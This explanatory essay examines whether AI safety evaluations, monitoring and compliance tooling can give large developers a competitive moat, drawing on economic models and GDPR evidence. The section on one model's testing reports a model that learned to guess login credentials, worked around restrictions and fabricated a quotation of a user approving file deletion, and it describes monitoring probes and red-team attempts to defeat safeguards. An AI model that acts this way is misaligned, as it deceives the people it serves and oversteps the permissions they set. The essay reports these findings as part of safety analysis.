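# Can AI safety infrastructure become a competitive moat, and how have open standards prevented that?

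## What safety infrastructure is, and what would make it a moat

AI safety infrastructure is the set of evaluations, monitoring systems and compliance tools that developers use to find, limit and document the dangers of their AI models. Companies build some of it to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and some because a law or a large customer requires proof. All of it takes money and skilled staff, and the companies with the most of both already lead the market. This raises the competition policy question of whether safety infrastructure can become a moat, a lasting advantage that rivals cannot copy, buy or do without at a similar cost. Other industries have faced similar questions about shared technical requirements and have usually responded with open standards, with success in some cases and failure in others. An open standard is a published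 specification that anyone may read and implement on fair or free terms, made by a process open to those it affects.

### One model from training to release

Claude Fable 5.1 is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's testing in about 200 pages. Anthropic, the American company that released the model in September 2026, is a frontier developer, which means it trains models at or near the limit of current capability.

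Safety work began while the model was still in training. Part of that training uses practice tasks that reward success, and Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks were rewarding the model for guessing login credentials. The model carried the habit into other tasks. Anthropic audited the whole set and removed the faulty tasks from future training runs.

Evaluations came next and overlapped with training. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic ran its evaluations on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points. For some biology tests it used a "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability.

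A test also needs an evaluation harness, the software that runs the test items on a model and records and scores the results. The harness can change the score. In ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test, a model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must produce a working attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress. The unrestricted version of the model averaged 11.80 points in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness prompted it to continue after it had stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Across both set-ups, it completed the attack in 222 of 410 runs.

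Test questions lose much of their value once a model has trained on them, so testers hold some back. Anthropic did this with 110 web-browsing scenarios that test whether hidden instructions on a page can hijack the model. It ran most evaluations in-house but also used outside testers. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, using more than 6,500 requests.

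It is less clear how Anthropic turns the scores into a decision. Reviewing the successor model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides largely by feel, without saying what result would have crossed the next threshold for biological risk. He agreed with the decision itself. If his complaint is right, a rival with all the same tests would still lack the judgement Anthropic relies on, which comes from people who have done this many times.

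The monitoring stack is the set of classifiers, logs and review processes that check a model in use for misuse or misbehaviour. Anthropic already had it running when its own staff used Fable 5.1. It detected the model working around a restriction to finish a task in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete some files or jobs, and it made up a quotation of the user approving the deletion.

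All traffic from public users also passes through a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity for signs of cybersecurity work. The probe sends whatever it flags to a separate AI model, and their combined results determine whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked, an older, weaker model answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. Customers of the June version also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

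Compliance tooling is the software, templates and staff procedures that produce the evidence a rule or a customer requires. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, Anthropic hires outside evaluators and uses their findings in launch decisions. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each model and a periodic risk report covering all its models. Much of this paperwork reuses results from evaluations and monitoring, which is one reason the cost of compliance is hard to separate from the cost of safety work a company would have done anyway.

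The release came in two forms with identical parameters. The general public got Fable 5.1, with the full safeguards. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

### Four tests for a moat

A company can own all of this and still have no moat. The advantage has to pass four tests:

- Need: rivals must have the thing in order to compete, because the law, their customers or the technology requires it.
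- Cost: rivals cannot build it or rent it for a similar outlay.
- Control: the owner decides who else gets it, and on what terms.
- Duration: the advantage lasts, and does not vanish with the next round of models.

The claim fails if any one of these conditions is not met. Every serious developer may well need ExploitBench, but its harness is available to others, so no developer controls it.

Some security specialists say approvingly that safety is a moat. AI Village's *The Moat for AI*, an opinion piece from around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, argues that no company has a lasting lead in the models themselves, and that the value lies in the teams who keep them under control. Its main example is Google, which has 20 years of experience in fighting spam and similar abuse. This argument rests on cost and duration, since such experience takes years to build. But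 the piece also says that younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to compete with Google on safety, and it advises firms that run open models to pay a specialist supplier such as HiddenLayer for most of the protection. Safety does not meet the cost test where a specialist sells equivalent protection at a reasonable price. The essay makes a fair case that safety work is valuable, but its case that rivals cannot get it is much weaker.

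A company can also gain an edge without owning anything scarce, by making it more expensive for others to compete, even at some cost to itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. One way to do it would be to push for a rule that is expensive to follow. The rule creates the need, and the cost test then depends on whether small firms can comply about as cheaply as large ones.

### Four senses of "open"

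People who recommend open standards as the remedy can mean different things by "open". The text of the standard may be free to read. Anyone, including a small company, may be able to take part when the standards body (an organisation in which companies and others agree on technical specifications) writes or revises the text. The patents may be free to use. There may also be working code that anyone can run for free.

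A published standard can still be covered by patents, as the video format H.264 was. The International Telecommunication Union publishes the text at no charge, and volunteers wrote a good free encoder, x264, but companies that built the format into their products, such as browser makers, owed royalties to the patent holders.

Even when a standard is open in all four senses, a newcomer can get stuck at the next stage if customers want proof that its product complies. Conformity assessment is the testing, auditing or certifying that provides this proof, and accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do it. Both can be scarce even when the standard's text is free. If an owner refuses to open a system at all, governments sometimes impose an interoperability mandate, a legal duty to let rivals' products connect on published terms. Free code still needs someone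 to keep it up to date, and it becomes a commons only when its users jointly, or a public body, maintain it for everyone.

The word has another meaning when it describes models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download and run its trained parameters, and open-source when the developer also releases the training data and code. Few well-known models meet the stricter definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

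Whether a developer releases its model weights doesn't determine whether its safety infrastructure is open. Anthropic has released no open-weight models (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*), but its staff worked with people from OpenAI and Google and university researchers on ExploitGym, a public test of 869 real software flaws. Open-weight developers, meanwhile, are not obliged to publish their own tests.

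### The market in late 2026

A few closed developers lead the field. They sell access to their models but don't release the parameters. Masnick names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading laboratories, while the newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive closed providers and describes a much more crowded open-weight field. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

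How far open-weight developers lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The table gives five of the results, with release months for the first three from Lambert.

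| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models at 323, which put it 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's had risen from 64 to 93 days within a month. In Europe, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported that month.

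Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. Such figures may understate the gap for two reasons. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions. That analysis starts from older models, so its exact numbers may no longer hold.

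Price, however, favors open models. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. That lead matters little to a buyer whose task either model can do. A lead of three to six months is worth a lot of money in this market, but it hardly passes the duration test by itself, because the closed developers have to win it again with every release.

Open-weight AI also has points of control. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, one of the main places developers get open models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the purchase could tie those developers to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and neutral between chips.

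### The suspicion and the reply

Some commentators suspect that safety demands protect incumbents. When several leading laboratories asked on the same day for strict limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they might simply want rules that cement their position and block new competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the warnings come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode the American companies' commercial advantage.

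Supporters of these demands reply that the dangers are real and that only the largest models pose them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for the company's less capable Opus 5.

The "only" in that reply may not be true for long. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working one-click attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. Anyone can download GLM 5.3 and run it on their own machines, where its developer has no traffic to monitor.

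## How safety requirements can favour large firms in theory

A safety rule that costs every developer money can still leave some of them better off. Economists explained why in the 1980s, using cases such as coal mining and oil pipelines, and most of their argument applies to AI with little change. The argument has limits, because a slightly different rule can hurt the large firms too.

### Gaining from a rule that costs everyone money

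Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that pushing up a competitor's costs can make more sense than the textbook strategy of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until the competitor gives up. Under predatory pricing, the larger firm loses money faster because it sells more. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the price rises and the large firm gains even if nobody leaves the market. The large firm also doesn't need deep reserves. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

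Another example is the Pennington case, from American coal mining. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small mines, which relied on labour, than for large mechanised companies. The large companies paid higher wages too, but they could still benefit overall.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm gains from a rule if, with its own output unchanged, the price rises by more than its average cost. The price rise depends on how strongly the small firms and the customers react:

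price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost × supply response ÷ (supply response + demand response)

The supply response is the number of extra units the small firms offer when the price rises by 1, and the demand response is the number of units customers stop buying. Suppose the two are equal and a rule adds 4 to the small firms' cost per unit. The price then rises by 2, and the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than 2 per unit. The price rises by nearly the full 4 if customers hardly react to it, but the dominant firm gains nothing if they leave at the slightest increase.

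*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) analyses the general case, in which a firm controls a regulation or some other source of cost, and finds less clear-cut results. The price usually rises, but it can fall if the rule makes the small firms more responsive to price, since that leaves the dominant firm less room to charge more. The small firms can even profit if the price rises by more than their average costs do. Total welfare can fall, but it can also rise because some production moves from high-cost firms to a cheaper one. A large firm's gain from a rule therefore does not prove that society loses, even if we ignore the accidents that a safety rule prevents.

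### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Much safety spending doesn't grow with sales. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a million. A fixed cost like this doesn't change how much a firm wants to produce, but it does affect whether the firm can afford to stay in business.

Take a market of identical firms. At zero output, customers would pay 100 more than the cost of making a unit, and the price falls by 1 with each unit sold. Each firm chooses its quantity, taking the others' quantities as given, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. A firm does best by selling half of what the others leave it, so with *n* firms each sells 100/(n+1) units at a margin of 100/(n+1). If each must also pay a fixed safety cost F, its profit is:

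(100/(n+1))² − F

The table shows what happens as F rises.

| Fixed safety cost F | Surviving firms | Profit of each | Margin over unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 395 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 410 | 3 | 215 | 25 |
| 620 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 630 | 2 | 481 | 33 |
| 1,112 | 1 | 1,388 | 50 |

When F, the amount each firm must spend on safety, is 390, four firms earn 10 each. At 410, all four would lose money, so one leaves, and the remaining three earn 215 each despite spending more on safety. Customers buy 75 units instead of 80 and pay 5 more for each. They lose about 388 in total, while the firms together gain 605. Part of that gain is a real saving, because the industry now pays for three safety programmes instead of four.

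If the cost rises to 395, no firm leaves and everyone's profit halves. At 620, one firm leaves, but the remaining three earn only 5 each, less than the original 10. An incumbent that lobbies for a costly rule therefore takes a risk, because it gains only if the cost is high enough to push a rival out but not so high that it outweighs the extra profit from the rival's exit.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that the gain does not depend on particular numbers. In the example, a fifth firm has stayed out, so F must be at least 278, the amount each of five firms would earn before paying F. The four firms therefore make at most 400 − 278 = 122 each. If F rises to 400, one of them leaves and the others make 625 − 400 = 225 each. The same reasoning applies whenever the gain from losing a competitor grows as the number of competitors falls, as it does in most standard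 models of competition among a few firms.

The firm behind the rule may bear more of the cost than its rivals do. Its fixed cost could rise by 225 from 390 while its rivals' rose by only 20, and it would break even as long as one rival left. By contrast, a rise in variable costs is typically unprofitable for the firm if its own costs rise as much as its rivals'. Hviid and Olczak also found that a somewhat less efficient firm can use fixed costs to exclude a more efficient one.

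Because the four firms are identical, the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which one has to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals infer that a firm pushing for such a rule must intend to stay. This requires the rivals to know which firm pushed for it. In an earlier two-firm paper with the same title, *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Olczak (2005) found that the strategy cannot be profitable if the firms set their output at the same time and can't tell whether a rival's lobbying or the government's own initiative produced the new cost. It can be profitable for a firm that gets its product to market first. A developer that already serves most of the large customers has a similar advantage over a newcomer.

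In the two-firm case, there is also an upper limit on the safety cost that benefits the incumbent. With the same demand and no safety cost, two firms earn 1,111 each. If the incumbent commits to the monopoly output of 50 units, its rival can earn at most 625, so a fixed safety cost F above 625 keeps the rival out. The incumbent then earns 2,500 − F, which is more than 1,111 only if F is below 1,389. If F is 1,500, the incumbent has the whole market but earns only 1,000. An incumbent that already moves first earns 1,250 while sharing the market, so its limit is 1,250.

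These gains last only as long as the cost does. If a free set of shared tests lowered F from 410 back to 390, a fourth firm could return, and the three incumbents would each earn 10 again.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

A supplier can also have an advantage because its customers find it hard to switch. A company that builds a model into its work develops prompts, tools and staff routines around it. Safety paperwork can make switching harder. If a hospital's risk assessment relies on one supplier's test reports, the hospital has to redo much of the assessment when it changes supplier.

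Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled what such switching costs do to safety. A vendor chooses how open to inspection its system is (*t*) and how much it does to reduce harm (*e*). A business customer adopts the system if *t* reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it (*m*). With the sensitivity of detection set to 1, as in their numerical example, the chances of harm and of usable evidence are:

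chance of harm: q = θ − e (never below zero)

chance of evidence: p = 1 − exp(−t − m)

Here θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. The vendor receives a fixed benefit from the sale, pays for *t* and *e*, and faces an expected penalty of L × q × (p + Δ), where L is the size of the penalty and Δ is the extra exposure that independent auditors create. The customer pays for its monitoring and bears a loss of κ × q × (1 − δp/(1 + s)), where κ is its exposure to harm, δ is the share it could recover with good evidence, and *s* is the cost of switching. When *s* is high, evidence is nearly useless to the customer, because the customer cannot credibly threaten to leave.

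The vendor does best by meeting the inspection requirement exactly, since being more open would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Its effort to reduce harm, up to the point where no risk remains, is:

e = (L/k) × (H + Δ), with H = 1 − exp(−t − m)/(1 + m)

where *k* measures how expensive that effort is. H is slightly larger than the chance of evidence, because a vendor that reduces harm also gives its customer less reason to look closely. Higher switching costs lower *m*, which lowers H and then *e*. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance: the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less about the harm than would be best for society.

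In the example, the initial risk is 0.6, the inspection minimum is 0.2 and the other basic parameters are 1. With a switching cost of 9 and no independent audit, the chance of harm is 0.37. Cutting the switching cost to 1 lowers it to 0.27, and adding an audit exposure of 1 as well lowers it to zero. The audit matters more than the switching cost here, because an exposure of about 0.42 would bring the chance of harm to zero at any switching cost.

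The model has only one vendor, so it can't show a competitor failing to win the customer. It also treats the switching cost as given, although a real vendor might design its reports to be hard to transfer. The model's numbers don't come from data. But it suggests that this kind of moat need not reflect better safety. A locked-in customer stays with a supplier whose paperwork is complete, which gives the supplier less reason to do the harder safety work behind that paperwork.

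### Customers who pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has a more hopeful result. In its model, one AI provider sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider therefore invests in safety even though it suffers none of the damage.

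The provider first chooses an amount of safety training *n*, measured in data points. It then negotiates a fee with each customer. Next, each customer decides how much safety training of its own (*k*) to add, and finally the customers compete in quantities, as the firms in the fixed-cost example do. A customer's cost per unit is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents, and β reflects how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training is less useful for a particular job than the customer's own data. Each customer adds training until the total reaches the customer's preferred level. The provider's training saves customers money up to that level, but makes the final product safer only beyond it.

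The provider receives only a share φ of what its customers gain, so it may invest too little. If it charges subscriptions, training data costs everyone the same and the customers still do some training themselves, the provider chooses *n* = (*m*φρ)^(1/(1−ρ)), where *m* is now the number of customers. If φ and ρ are both one half, *n* is 6.25 with 10 customers and 100 with 40, whereas the whole industry's profit would be highest at 25 and 400. The customers, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another.

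Larger providers also have an advantage in these numbers. Because one round of training serves every customer, a provider with four times as many customers does sixteen times as much training. Tsoy found that a legal minimum for safety never reduces total investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might make the provider leave the market. The provider's income grows with the number of customers, while the cost of meeting the minimum does not. If several providers faced the same strict minimum, the one with the fewest customers would probably be the first to leave, as the fourth firm is when F reaches 410.

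Tsoy covers rival providers only in a brief extension. Rivals lower fees but don't change safety investment, as long as switching is somewhat difficult. An open-weight model has a similar effect because customers can threaten to use it instead. A customer that switched to it would generally end up with less safety training in total, because the extension assumes that nobody upstream has added any to the open-weight model.

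The two models differ in what customers pay for. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the customer buys once the system meets the inspection minimum, and the price doesn't depend on how much harm the vendor prevents. In Tsoy's, customers pay more for an AI model that causes fewer accidents. Tsoy's account seems more plausible for frequent, visible mistakes, such as wrong advice or offensive replies, because a business soon hears about them. Burnat and Davidson's fits harms that take time to surface or are hard to trace to the AI model.

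Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. This matters a great deal for frontier developers because much of their most expensive testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra so that a stranger can't use the same AI model to make a pathogen. If customers won't pay for that protection, a legal requirement is one of the few ways to get it, and that brings back the problem of fixed costs. Tsoy's model also assumes that the businesses are alike, that enforcement is perfect and that access to AI doesn't let any business drive out its competitors.

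### Inventing a way to comply, then seeking a stricter rule

Besides lobbying for a rule or obeying it, a firm can change what the regulator thinks is practical. Puller (2006) studied this for environmental rules in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. The regulator announces a standard, and firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator then adjusts the standard based on the results, and finally the firms compete. This regulator wants the best outcome for society, so a firm can profit from the regulator's decisions without corruption or undue influence.

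An inventive firm faces two opposing incentives. If it finds a cheaper method, the regulator will probably tighten the standard, which raises the firm's own costs. Puller calls this the ratchet effect, and it is a reason to invent less. But the tighter standard also raises its rivals' costs, which is a reason to invent more. In Puller's numerical version the rule adds the following to the cost of each unit:

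αx + 0.09x² − 0.25xI

Here *x* is the share of pollution the standard removes, *I* is the firm's innovation, and α is how hard it is for the firm to comply.

When the regulator cannot commit to its first standard, a monopolist invents nothing because it has no rivals to burden, and society gets 83% of the possible improvement. Two equal competitors facing the same regulator do invent, because each wants to burden its rival or avoid being burdened itself, and society gets 99%.

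The result changes when one firm finds compliance much harder. Puller held the stronger firm's α at 0.25 and raised the weaker firm's. At first the stronger firm had almost no reason to invent more, because the regulator eased the standard to preserve competition. When the weaker firm's α was between about 0.6 and 0.8, the stronger firm invented a great deal and the regulator set a standard so strict that the weaker firm left, because the cleaner product was worth more than the lost competition. Above that range, the regulator preferred not to regulate, and both firms stayed. These thresholds depend on the formulas Puller chose, and he doesn't offer them as general results.

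Puller gives several examples that seem to fit. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while smaller producers were far behind. DuPont supported the international limits on CFCs and planned to stop making them ahead of schedule. The head of the UN Environment Programme said of the negotiations, "It was all who was going to gain an edge over who". Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. The oil company Unocal showed California's regulator that cleaner petrol was affordable without mentioning its pending patents on it, and later won the right to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

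An AI developer could do the same with a cheap, reliable way to detect misuse. It could show the regulator that the method works and ask for a rule requiring every developer to detect misuse equally well. The rule might make the public safer, as the restrictions on CFCs did, but a rival without the method would still struggle to comply.

Sharing the method weakens this strategy but also reduces innovation. When Puller let a fifth of each firm's technology pass to the other, innovation fell from 0.08 to 0.06 and welfare hardly changed. When four-fifths passed, both firms stopped innovating and welfare fell by about 3%. Open safety methods can therefore remove a moat but also weaken firms' incentive to invent such methods, unless someone else pays for the research.

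### What the models predict

If safety rules work as the fixed-cost model describes, an expensive new rule should make small firms leave the market or stay out of it, and the survivors' margins should rise. Survivors earning more even after paying for compliance is stronger evidence for the model than exit alone, since a costly rule can close small firms without making anyone else richer. Economists have measured some of these effects in other regulated industries. The lock-in model also predicts that where switching is hardest, the rate of incidents should get worse while the paperwork stays in good order.

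A large firm that wants to exclude rivals should prefer requirements with a fixed cost, such as a compulsory audit of every developer, to those whose cost grows with a firm's size. Suppose that, with the same demand, a large firm sells 45 units and earns 2,025, while a small one with higher unit costs sells 10 and earns 100. A requirement that costs each firm 120 closes the small firm, and the large one, now alone, earns 2,380. A requirement that costs 3 per unit takes slightly more from the large firm, 132, but the small firm survives, and profits fall to 1,936 for the large firm and 81 for the small one. The preference for fixed costs depends on the firms being unequal. With four identical firms earning 10 each, a charge of 2 per unit also drives one out and leaves the others earning 210 each, almost as much as they would earn after a fixed increase in costs.

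Support for regulation is hard to interpret without such details. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to AI. Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. AI seems especially exposed to capture because it changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Hviid and Olczak likewise warn officials not to assume that a firm is public-spirited because it argues for a rule that seems to be against its own interests. But a developer that sincerely fears its technology would ask for strict rules too. Its motives are easier to judge by whether it shares its means of compliance. A developer that calls for a demanding standard and publishes its own cheap way of meeting it gives up much of the advantage it could have had under Puller's model.

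## What compliance costs have done to competition

The best measurements of how a costly rule affects competition come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, and breaking it can bring a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Within about a week of enforcement beginning on 25 May 2018, Google and Facebook had a larger share of one of the markets it affected, although lawmakers did not write it to help large technology companies.

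### Which suppliers websites kept

Most websites use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video and social media buttons. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors' servers when a page loads, so recording the traffic shows which vendors a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) recorded this traffic for more than 27,000 popular websites in Europe, North America and elsewhere. Their software opened each site in a Chrome browser that appeared to be in France, once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018.

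The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. About three-quarters of the fall came within days, which suggests most sites waited until the last minute. The average site cut advertising vendors the most, by 24%.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. A vendor's market share here is its share of all links between websites and vendors. Across all vendors, the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. The table shows the four largest categories. Its last column covers sites that used both the leading vendor and a competitor and then dropped one of them.

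| Service | HHI before | HHI one week after | Leading vendor | Sites that kept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | Google's ad platform | 98.9% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | Google APIs | 74.3% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | Google Analytics | 93.5% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | Facebook | 87.2% |

An index of 171 is still very low, so the 17% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The changes in single categories matter more. American regulators at the time considered a market highly concentrated above 2,500 points and looked closely at mergers that added more than 100. Audience measurement was already far above 2,500, and it gained 239 points in about a week without any merger.

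Google's share of all the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen by 6%. Both still lost customers. Google Analytics fell from 78% of the sites to 72%, and Facebook from 50% to 45%. The two companies had a larger share of a smaller market. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or profits, so their results can't show whether Google ended up richer, as the fixed-cost model in the previous section predicts for firms that survive a costly rule.

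The cause also differs from the one in that model. Compliance costs drove few vendors out of the EU, and the largest vendor to leave had appeared on only 101 sites. Instead, websites chose which vendors to keep. A site that shared data with a careless vendor could be fined itself, so it had a reason to keep the vendors it trusted or needed most. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by only 6% among the rest. It rose about equally on sites with and without a known system for asking visitors' consent, so visitors' preference for familiar names doesn't explain the result. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the large vendors may have offered a better product or better compliance.

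A shared standard did not give websites a strong enough reason to choose smaller vendors. The advertising industry had agreed on a common way for websites to pass on visitors' consent choices, which made compliance simpler for small vendors. Google and Facebook had not joined it, so a site that used them had to send each a separate signal. That should have made the two companies less attractive, but sites usually kept them.

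### How long the effect lasted

By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before, and overall concentration was less than 1% above its starting level. Advertising was the main exception among the large categories, with concentration 6% above its starting level. The journal version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), also emphasises that the effect persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

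Johnson and colleagues offer two explanations for the recovery. The industry was growing anyway, and websites may have stopped expecting fines, since regulators fined none of them over their vendors in 2018. Differences between countries support the second explanation. Sites whose visitors came mainly from countries with lax regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July. Sites whose visitors came mainly from countries where regulators had a strict reputation took until the end of the year.

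Individual vendors' losses were more lasting than the averages show. Sites restored only about a third of the links they had cut, and most of the recovery came from new links to other vendors already in the market. The small market for privacy compliance tools also grew and became much more concentrated (its index rose from 3,825 to 5,985), although few sites bought these tools.

The later figures are less reliable than the early ones. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no clean control group, because websites outside the EU also had to obey the law when they served Europeans. But separate data on 1,322 of the sites show almost no change in the two months before enforcement, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the sudden drop. The advantage only partly met the duration test. Steady fines might have made it last, and Johnson and colleagues regard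 the first week as the better guide to what serious enforcement would do.

### Apps that closed and apps that never appeared

Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they had received from apps in the long run. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite this study as an example of what consumers lose when a rule keeps products off the market.

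The exits alone are weak evidence about competition, because an app isn't a company and developers may have withdrawn apps with hardly any users rather than update them. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because some of the missing apps would have become serious competitors, and nobody can tell which. The estimated consumer loss depends on the model's assumptions about how people would have used apps that don't exist, and it leaves out whatever people gained in privacy.

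### Middle-sized firms may pay most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, estimates how much of the wage bill goes on following government rules, using data on the occupations at each workplace and the tasks in each occupation. The average is 1.34%. The share rises with the size of the workplace until it has about 500 employees and then falls. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest firms would instead spend the largest share of their budgets on it.

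A likely reason is that many American rules exempt small employers. A growing firm loses these exemptions one by one, well before it is large enough to spread the cost of a compliance department thinly. However, the estimates count only a firm's own staff, so they miss what a ten-person company pays an outside lawyer, and the real burden on the smallest firms may be higher.

Compliance can be expensive for large firms too. O'Keefe and Frazier quote an estimate that the bank HSBC was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance with rules against financial crime, equivalent to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. A bank must check its customers and their payments, so this cost grows with its business. The cost of monitoring an AI model also grows partly with use, because every extra user produces more traffic to check.

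### What the EU's AI Act might cost

Many of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to uses it treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. At the top of both ranges, the total is about 8.5% of the system's value.

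The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, published a much higher estimate that year: a company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Nearly all of that sum is the cost of setting up a quality management system (the documented procedures by which a company checks its own work) and running it for a year. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the highest figures apply only to a company that has no such system yet, and that only a small share of AI systems would count as high-risk.

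The critics are probably right about the typical company, but a newcomer has no system yet. €400,000 is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns €10 million and 0.08% for one that earns €500 million, and the leading laboratories earn far more. The cost figures are all forecasts, because these duties have not taken effect. They also cover the rules for high-risk uses, which are separate from the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

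### Whom the frontier laws bind

Lawmakers can address this disparity by exempting small developers. California and New York enacted laws on frontier models in late 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and combine this with a test of the developer's annual revenue. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists these thresholds alongside the EU's.

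| Law | Training compute above | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties only above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Applies only above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties only above $500 million |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None |

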